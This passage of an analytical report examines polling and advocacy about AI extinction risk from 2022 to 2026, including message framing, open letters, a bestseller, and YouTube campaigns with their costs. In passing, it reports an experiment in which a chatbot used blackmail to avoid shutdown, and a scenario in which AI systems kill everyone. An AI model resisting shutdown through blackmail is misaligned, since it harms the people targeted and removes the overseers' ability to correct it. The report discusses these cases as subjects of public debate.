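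For example, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are fighting data centres, according to the same essay, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise. They could slow AI development by accident. But a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power or building somewhere else, without making its AI any safer.

### The case for naming extinction

A campaign's warning has to justify the policy the campaign wants. Someone who fears losing their job has good reason to want retraining or better unemployment benefits, but little reason to support an international ban on superintelligence. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all want to halt some AI development, which makes sense mainly to people who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. If these groups campaigned on the risks chatbots pose to children, they might win more supporters,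 but for a different policy.

An organisation that believes AI could kill everyone but talks in public only about homework and companionship apps would also be less than candid, and could be accused of exploiting parents' fears. Journalists would easily find the mismatch, because most of these groups have already published their beliefs.

The audience matters too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that ControlAI, with a team of three, used direct warnings to win public backing for AI safety measures from over a hundred British parliamentarians. A politician who sits through a briefing gives the argument more time than someone scrolling past an advert. Kestin and Soares likewise found that an audience's estimates of the risk rose after an hour of discussion, though its members had chosen to come.

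Public opinion may also have changed since the American message ranking of October 2025. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues for Americans but had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. The OpenAI incident that made catastrophe plausible to the Engagious groups happened after that. Nobody appears to have repeated the message ranking since then.

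Trippenbach and colleagues would probably answer that famous scientists had been warning of extinction for three years without creating a mass movement, or even much sustained interest in online searches. They suspect that people who work on AI safety misjudge what persuades everyone else because they are unusually willing to think about death. They could also accept that direct warnings work in a briefing but argue that politicians still need voters behind them once the industry starts to lobby.

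The lack of a mass movement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the team's own survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and that concern hadn't produced a mass movement either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts about 300 people at a PauseAI march in London with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition that stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. But joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition, and the petition was about a single local project.

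The two approaches don't have to compete. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab points out that some climate groups made the idea of a "climate emergency" mainstream while others fought for specific changes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found little sign that extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms. The rankings are a good reason not to open a mass advertising campaign with extinction, but they don't give much reason to leave it out of an argument for a treaty whose purpose is to prevent it.

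### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports people's objections, which a low ranking doesn't show. The group asked 1,101 American adults on Prolific whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, and why. One researcher coded the written answers of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, and another reviewed the coding. An answer could count towards several themes.

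| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 answers |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm, for instance because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

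Many of the people in the top row objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Some found it unfair or exaggerated, including a few who thought AI deserved attention. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. The comparison may therefore have reduced support for the statement, but it also makes clear that the signatories mean something far worse than job losses. Rethink Priorities suggests testing versions with and without it.

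It is unclear whether people took "alongside" to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list. A person who rejects the first reading might accept the second, so the 2023 result partly measures a reaction to the wording.

The "not yet" answers fit the theory that people underestimate fast growth. One respondent felt reassured because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. Many seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today, without asking how long the preparations would take. These answers date from 2023, and today's AI systems give people much less reason to feel reassured this way. Other people said that AI only does what its programmers tell it, or that someone could always switch it off. Campaigners could try explaining to them why this may be wrong. Nobody knows how many would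 change their minds, because the reasons people give often aren't what drives their opinion.

Respondents younger than the median age of 30 were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43% to 28%) and less likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (19% to 28%). Similarly, the youngest adults in the American message ranking were less dismissive of existential risk than most groups. With younger audiences, campaigners may have more trouble arguing that AI risk matters as much as other causes than arguing that AI could cause extinction. But Rethink Priorities looked for many such differences in a small sample that didn't match the US population, so another survey might not find these age differences.

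Only about 3% mentioned science fiction, which campaigners often worry about. Participants in the 2026 Engagious groups brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, but still found the danger plausible.

### Warnings from people who sell AI

When the head of an AI company warns of extinction, some people think the warning is advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful and so attracts investors. Others suspect the company wants favourable rules, such as licences too expensive for smaller rivals. Around the first international AI safety summit in 2023, a director at the foundation Luminate argued that the narrow focus on the most advanced AI "serves only the Big Tech corporations" (Luminate's *Move slow and fix things* reports the remark alongside a poll on present harms).

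Many people are receptive to this suspicion. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. The suspicion isn't among the reasons for disagreeing that Rethink Priorities listed, but Rethink Priorities asked people about the statement, not its signatories.

A selfish motive would make the warning less informative, though not false. If executives would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the public learns very little from hearing them say it. Campaigners therefore do better to rely on evidence that people can check, and on scientists with no financial interest in AI. Many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics, and the case for the risk doesn't depend on the executives' word.

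The charge that AI companies are seeking rules that favour them is stronger for some policies than for others. Licensing could well protect established companies, and a slowdown could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead. A ban on superintelligence would block the systems that the leading companies are racing to build, so it is hard to see how it would favour them. The companies' political spending also doesn't show a single motive. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a super PAC aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes that PAC.

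People sometimes accept alarming forecasts from AI companies. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Most of them were already worried about jobs, so they may have agreed without trusting him. Extinction is less familiar, and who makes the forecast probably matters more when people have no opinion of their own.

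Campaigners can also turn distrust of the companies into an argument for regulation. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) drew on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups. According to Diffusion's summary of the results, *UK Compass*, the argument that regulation would limit the power of tech billionaires was the only one tested that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. A campaign that used this argument would find it hard to also cite Elon Musk's fear of extinction as a reason for concern.

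## Opinion polls, 2022 to 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory has put its open question about the causes of human extinction to five samples of 300 Americans since December 2022.

| Survey | Named AI | Change (points) | Margin of error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
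| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The margins cover only sampling error, the chance differences in who is sampled. The standard error of the latest change is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. The 10-point rise is 2.7 times as large. If awareness hadn't changed, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys would differ by this much. The true rise could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17. The change between April 2023 and April 2024 may well be chance, but chance can't explain the 27-point rise over the whole period, which has a margin of about 6 points.

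The Observatory also thinks that awareness is rising faster, though it admits that this conclusion is more speculative. Awareness rose by 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys, compared with 0.45 points a month over the 20 months before. The difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so a steady climb since 2024 would also fit the data. The group suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems caused the latest rise, which is plausible, although the survey question can't show where people got the idea. It also writes that higher awareness makes regulation significantly more likely, but the survey doesn't test that claim.

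The survey probably has bigger weaknesses than sampling error. All the respondents came from Prolific, and people who earn money from online surveys may have heard about AI risk sooner than other Americans. This would affect the measured level of awareness more than the trend, provided that the panel attracts the same sort of people each year. Otto Barten doesn't consider any single figure very meaningful and puts more weight on the trend. The format also limits each answer to three risks, so if fewer people think of pandemics than in 2022, more people can list AI without anyone fearing it more.

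A larger British survey shows how much the share of people naming AI depends on such details. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 1,452 people on the same panel, and weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other traits. Only 9% named AI, compared with the Observatory's 15% for Americans a few months earlier. Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). The gap between 9% and 15% is too large to be chance, but it could come from the country, the weighting or the rules for counting an answer. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often. Rethink Priorities suggested that this might only be because they named climate change less often, which left room for another answer.

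### Polls that name the risk

The percentages are much higher when the pollster brings up the danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 11% were not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Campaigns about loss of control therefore warn about the danger that fewer people chose. However, rules against misuse and rules against loss of control overlap, since both require someone to test what a model can do.

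Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. That total would be 37% without the respondents who saw a moderate risk.

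In a poll from the same week, most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were more hopeful about AI's contribution to science (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

These polls followed public warnings from AI company staff and calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies, so they may have measured concern near a peak. But in September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, which suggests that the news did not shift all opinions about AI.

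### What the wording does

The 34% figure measures awareness and the 73% figure measures concern, so they are compatible even though the surveys were about a month apart. The difference is easier to see in the polls of spring 2023, when several pollsters asked Americans about the same danger within a few weeks.

| What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the single likeliest cause of human extinction from a list | 4% picked AI |
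| Write down three likely causes | 12% named AI |
| Rate the chance that AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% said at least moderately likely |
| Rate the chance within 50 years | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| Rate the chance with no time limit | 44% said very or somewhat likely |
| Say how concerned they were that AI might end the human race | 46% were very or somewhat concerned |
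| Choose whether AI will threaten or help humanity | 54% said threaten |

The second row comes from the Observatory, and the last from The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). The others come from Rethink Priorities, which polled 2,444 adults in April 2023 and compared the results with recent YouGov polls.

A time limit makes a large difference to the answers, because people who answer without one may be thinking of the distant future. The word "concerned" is even vaguer. Rethink Priorities points out that it can refer to how likely people think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Almost everyone would find extinction bad, so people can truthfully say they are concerned about it even if they consider it unlikely. The wording of Quinnipiac's 2026 question, about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, also makes it easy to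 say yes. The 73% result can't be read as a 19-point rise from Quinnipiac's 54% in 2023, because the earlier question made people choose between a threat and a benefit.

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster asks them to accept or reject. The 59% who endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023 probably include some of them.

How a poll describes AI can change its results. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Opinion surely didn't change that much in that time, but the description may not explain the whole gap, since Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes.

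People are more likely to name AI as a possible cause of extinction when they choose from a list, but less likely to name other risks. When YouGov let British people pick up to three causes from a list, about 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. Climate change fell from 58% unprompted to 38% from the list, partly because people picked fewer items from the list than they wrote down. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may have gained because the danger doesn't occur to people but seems plausible once someone mentions it, or because they think of it but don't want to look silly.

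The April 2023 poll included a rough check for whether embarrassment affected people's answers. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that they would be more candid about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. People may have been hiding some of their own belief, or they may have overestimated everyone else's. If embarrassment does affect answers, some of the rise in the Observatory's series could come from people who already had the fear and now feel free to write it down. That would still be progress for campaigners who want to widen the range of respectable opinion.

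### Stop, pause or slow down

Answers to policy questions depend just as much on the choices offered, as two more polls help show. One is from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025). The other, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, is reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | Choices | Result |
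|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% unsure |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

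Politico's figures include no option to slow down, so some of the 48% who chose a pause presumably wanted something milder. When Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as an option about two weeks later, it was the most popular answer, and only 30% wanted to stop. The CBS poll likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

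Quinnipiac's 30% looks surprisingly high, given that very few people in the CBS poll wanted a full stop. This is probably because Quinnipiac described a stop that would last only until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI systems, which is close to what PauseAI asks for. So 30% is probably the best available estimate of support for PauseAI's position when people can choose something less drastic, but it doesn't show that most Americans want a pause.

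Independent safety standards have far more support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet them "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Unlike many questions about AI rules, this one mentioned a drawback, though not one that people would notice in their own lives. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty includes a similar requirement. No poll here asked about the rest of the treaty, such as a halt that would also bind foreign governments.

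Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown with awareness. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities attributed its lower figure to more neutral wording. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the pause letter, while one YouGov version said more than a thousand had. Rethink Priorities also mentioned that other leaders disagreed, but one of YouGov's versions did too and still found 60% support, so that mention can't explain the whole gap.

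Politico's 48% to 31% in 2026 is no higher than any of these, although the share of Americans who named AI in the Observatory's survey had nearly tripled since April 2023. The questions differ too much to show that support fell, but if low awareness were the main obstacle to support for a pause, the polls should show some increase by now. More likely, many people were willing to endorse a pause before they had thought much about extinction. These polls also don't test Barten's doubt that a majority would back rules aimed specifically at extinction, because none of the questions gave extinction as the reason for the rule.

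### Which attitudes go with support

In the April 2023 poll, people were more likely to support a pause if they worried more about AI, expected more harm from it, or thought it more likely to cause extinction within 50 years. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, but worry and belief in extinction were not reliably linked to support for one. Similarly, in the Oxford experiment, fear mattered more to support for a pause than to support for a regulator. People who think extinction is far-fetched can have other reasons to want a regulator.

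People also don't need to accept the whole argument about superintelligence to worry about AI or support a pause. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, yet more of them supported a pause. Worry about AI in daily life correlated most strongly with a general expectation of harm, less with a belief in extinction, and least with a belief in superhuman AI. These are correlations from a single poll, but they fit the message rankings, in which everyday harms did better than extinction.

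*Understanding support for AI regulation* drew on telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Whether people had heard of the EU's planned AI law depended mainly on how interested they were and whether they looked for information, whereas support for regulation was associated with their view of existing policy.

CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, they split almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president. Doubts about government and AI companies may be a bigger obstacle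 for campaigners than a lack of concern.

### Party and age

In 2023 the right was, if anything, more alarmed than the left. In a survey that May, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*). Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause on AI. By autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on nearly every measure.

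| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Politico) | 72% | 61% |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| Continue AI development (Politico) | 28% | 40% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% |
| Highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment (AP) | about 67% | about 40% |

Politico's rows group people by their 2024 vote, and the other rows group them by party. The pollsters, questions and elections also differ from those of 2023, so the comparison doesn't prove that the parties have changed places. But a new gap over the pause is what one would expect after President Trump came out against slowing down. The gap over regulation is older. In a Fox poll that Gizmodo also cites, 82% of Biden voters and 70% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% of Republicans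 lacked confidence in its ability to do so.

So far, Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how much to restrain AI than about whether to. Even among Trump's voters, slightly more wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China. That could make them less likely to support a national rule, and possibly more likely to support an international one that also binds China.

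Young people's views seem to have changed more than those of either party. When Quinnipiac reported in 2023 that Americans saw AI as a threat, its analyst said the youngest adults were the exception. In Fox News polls, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, to 63%. Among voters under 30, it rose by 13 points. By October 2026, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to express concern about the pace of AI.

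### Where AI ranks among public problems

These results don't measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey in 2025, AI ranked well down the list of concerns. In December 2025, AP and NORC asked Americans to name up to five issues for the government to work on in 2026. AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025) reports that about four in ten named health care and a third named the cost of living, and that immigration was another leading concern.

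In September 2026, the month of the Quinnipiac, Politico and CBS polls, only 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running open-ended question about the country. Poor leadership and the government came first with 30%, followed by inflation with 13%. Technology had been at 1% or less from March to August. In a sample of 1,000 people, 1% is ten people, so a doubling of interest could easily fail to show up in the results.

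But an issue can matter to many people and still score low on Gallup's question. Health care also got only 3% that month, though four in ten Americans had named it when AP and NORC let them list five issues. The environment got 1%. Gallup's figure shows that AI is hardly anybody's top concern, but it is little help in estimating how many people would put it fifth.

In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, 6% of voters chose AI as one of their two top issues. The poll also found that 25% of voters think humanity could go extinct but don't rank AI as an important issue. Kobe Yank-Jacobs and Lakshya Jain, the magazine's data director, argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this. Another possible explanation is that people who think extinction is unlikely, or that no one can prevent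 it, see little reason to vote on it.

Late in the year, AI was on the political agenda but not near the top. In an AP-NORC poll of registered voters before the November midterm elections, about four in ten wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, the same share as wanted investigations of the Trump administration. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports that about eight in ten gave high priority to lowering the cost of living and seven in ten to ending the war with Iran. When AP and NORC asked about AI by itself, eight in ten had said it was highly important to keep it under human control. Support was about half as high when voters considered AI laws alongside other priorities for Congress, although the two questions also differ in other ways.

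The exit polls seem to show a bigger change. AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and roughly nine in ten also named government corruption and the cost of living. When they had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). An investment analyst cited by the Free Press Journal therefore went too far in thinking the vote looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump.

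Most of the opposition to data centres also has little to do with extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed building one in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

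## Open letters, books, videos and other mass campaigns

Awareness rose steeply in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys between December 2022 and August 2026, and campaigners were warning the public throughout. Campaigners can usually document signatures, views, sales and press coverage, but few have collected the data to show what the public would have thought, or what a government would have done, without the warning. Mass campaigning is also fairly new. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade elite institutions before the movement turned to social media.

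### What followed the 2023 letters

Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute admitted that nobody had paused and that the race between AI companies had, if anything, intensified. Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun". Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, went on to found his own AI company, xAI (TAG24, *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*). There is no sign that the letter itself made companies go faster. GPT-4 had come out eight days before the letter, and OpenAI's rivals wanted to catch up anyway.

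The organisers claim a different success. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) that the aim was to make people feel safe voicing a worry they already had. This fits what happened after the letter came out. More than 30,000 people signed it, and two months later the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. But in between, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, which may have done as much to make the subject respectable. Nobody can say whether the executives would have signed without the first letter.

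Within days of the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking very carefully at it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament. In November, Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it set no limits on anyone's research.

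Von der Leyen's speech is the clearest case of the statement's influence, since she quoted it word for word. The summit is harder to credit to the statement because Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before it came out. That meeting followed the pause letter, but it also followed GPT-4 and Hinton's departure. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, was "pretty hopeful" about the British process as the best remaining chance of slowing AI down. The summit disappointed him in that respect, as the letter had.

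The effect on the public looks small. The Observatory's awareness figure rose from 7% to 12% between December 2022 and April 2023, when the pause letter was published but ChatGPT was also spreading. By the next survey a year later, it had risen only 3 more points, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. The extinction statement, Hinton's warnings and the Bletchley summit all came between those two surveys. Together with everything else that year, they probably raised awareness by less than 9 points and may not have raised it at all.

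One reason may be that the coverage didn't last. Wilson, who wants more public outreach, writes that extinction risk mostly disappeared from the major media after 2023. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, the press covered it as a leadership drama and paid little attention to AI safety. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, though researchers had been doing so in public for years.

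### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to look for a public response. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025 peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Interest grew over the four years, but unevenly and from a very low base, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on it. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose along with searches for "AI suicide" when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had used a chatbot. A small peak in searches for "AI extinction" that month seems to have been a side effect of the same news.

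"Near zero" is a relative measure here, because Google Trends doesn't publish the number of searches. It takes a phrase's share of all searches in each period, then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. If a chart compares several phrases, they are all scaled to the peak of the most popular one. Suppose that at their peaks, 2,000 in every billion searches are for "AI suicide" and 40 are for "AI regulation". The chart will show 100 and 2. If the share for "AI regulation" then triples, its line rises from 2 to 6, which is easy to miss. A flat line therefore shows that few people searched for "AI regulation" compared with "AI suicide", but it is weak evidence of how many people did.

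Searches are also a rough measure of interest. Someone who reads a whole article about the extinction statement may have no reason to look it up, and a search for "will AI kill us" doesn't count towards "AI extinction". The team warns that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation. Only timing links the suicides to searches about regulation, and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, may also have prompted some of those searches.

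The extinction statement briefly raised people's interest in extinction but did not noticeably raise their interest in regulation. Interest in regulation did rise when the press covered a boy's death. This fits the team's message ranking, in which messages about children did much better than messages about extinction. The data stop in September 2025, so they don't cover the response to the institute's next letter.

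### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening, according to the institute's newsletter. Some time after March 2026, the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures, more than four times the total for the pause letter. The total partly depends on how widely the organisers and their allies collect signatures, so it doesn't show that four times as many people agreed with the statement. An earlier count in the statement included 5,000 names from a petition by another campaign group, Ekō.

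The range of signatories was more unusual than their number. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fortune (2025) interpreted the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

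If that was the aim, it worked only partly. In Politico's poll eleven months later, Trump's voters leaned only slightly towards a pause, while Democrats favoured one by a wide margin. The gap might have been larger if Bannon and Beck hadn't signed, but conservative voters might have distrusted AI companies just as much without their signatures.

The statement's declared purpose was to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which means that people who hold this view also know that the others hold it. A senator who privately favours a ban may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a list with Rice and Bannon on it can remove that fear without changing anybody's mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, supported the statement for this reason and argued that a call like this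 doesn't need a detailed policy. On this view, visible signatures are themselves part of the effect. Nobody appears to have tested the idea by asking lawmakers how many colleagues they think would support a ban, before and after showing them the list.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti cites the letter as evidence of growing political momentum. But he wrote in September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents and Coxon's resignation, and his own group had been lobbying for a ban all along. Any of these could explain the momentum better than a letter from the previous autumn.

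In July 2026 a third kind of letter appeared, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, as Shivam reports in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By 6 October the letter had 1,386 signatures, about 1% of the superintelligence statement's total. But these signatories build AI systems, so their support gives governments evidence that part of the industry would accept limits, which signatures from the public can't provide. The letter asked for much less than a ban, and it is unclear whether as many employees would have signed a call for one.

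### A bestseller and a scenario

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. It sold well for a serious book, but people who buy a book with that title are often already interested in the subject. No published study appears to compare its readers with similar people who haven't read it. The closest thing to a measurement of its effect is the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, which measured the effect of an hour of discussion on an audience that mostly agreed beforehand. The book has probably worked partly through other media, since bestselling authors get interviews. For example, one of the two appeared on science presenter Hank Green's personal YouTube channel.

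*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the next few years of AI development almost month by month. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it got media attention but doubt that it moved the public, because its story depends on exponential growth, which most people find hard to imagine. This is a prediction based on psychology, and they offer no survey of readers to test it.

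Vice President J.D. Vance told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, but the White House continued to oppose limits on AI that year. Vance may not have been persuaded, or he may have been persuaded but other considerations mattered more.

### Videos and the cost of an hour

Paying popular creators is the quickest documented way to get views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total during 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's *SciShow* that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

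A video can reach many people without persuading them. Even Green, who made the sponsored episode and interviewed one of the book's authors, still leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. View counts also depend heavily on how a video is presented. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. That figure doesn't measure whether viewers came away more worried or wanted any particular law.

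Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, tried to compare channels by what they deliver for the money. They multiplied the minutes people watched by three weights, then divided by the cost, including the creator's time:

adjusted minutes per dollar = (minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The audience weight is higher for more influential viewers. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, and alignment measures how close that message is to the one the funder wants. Good channels got 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Mox, an events space that planned a fellowship for video creators, used 120 minutes in its pitch.

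| Way of getting attention | Minutes per dollar | Cost of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, adjusted | 150–300 | $0.20–0.40 |
| Mox's figure | 120 | $0.50 |
| Robert Miles's channel, unadjusted | about 32 | $1.90 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 | $6 |
| Adverts on YouTube | about 8 | about $7 |
| A Super Bowl advert | about 8 | $8 |

The third row is based on an estimate that Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber, got 31.6 million minutes of viewing for about $1 million. Abramovitch and Chen gave his audience a weight of 12, because everyone they asked named him first and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. This weight raises his result from 32 minutes per dollar to about 380. The table doesn't weight the YouTube adverts. Without the weight, Miles's channel got about four times as many minutes per dollar as the adverts,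 a much smaller advantage than comparing the first and fifth rows suggests. The figures for adverts also leave out the cost of making them.

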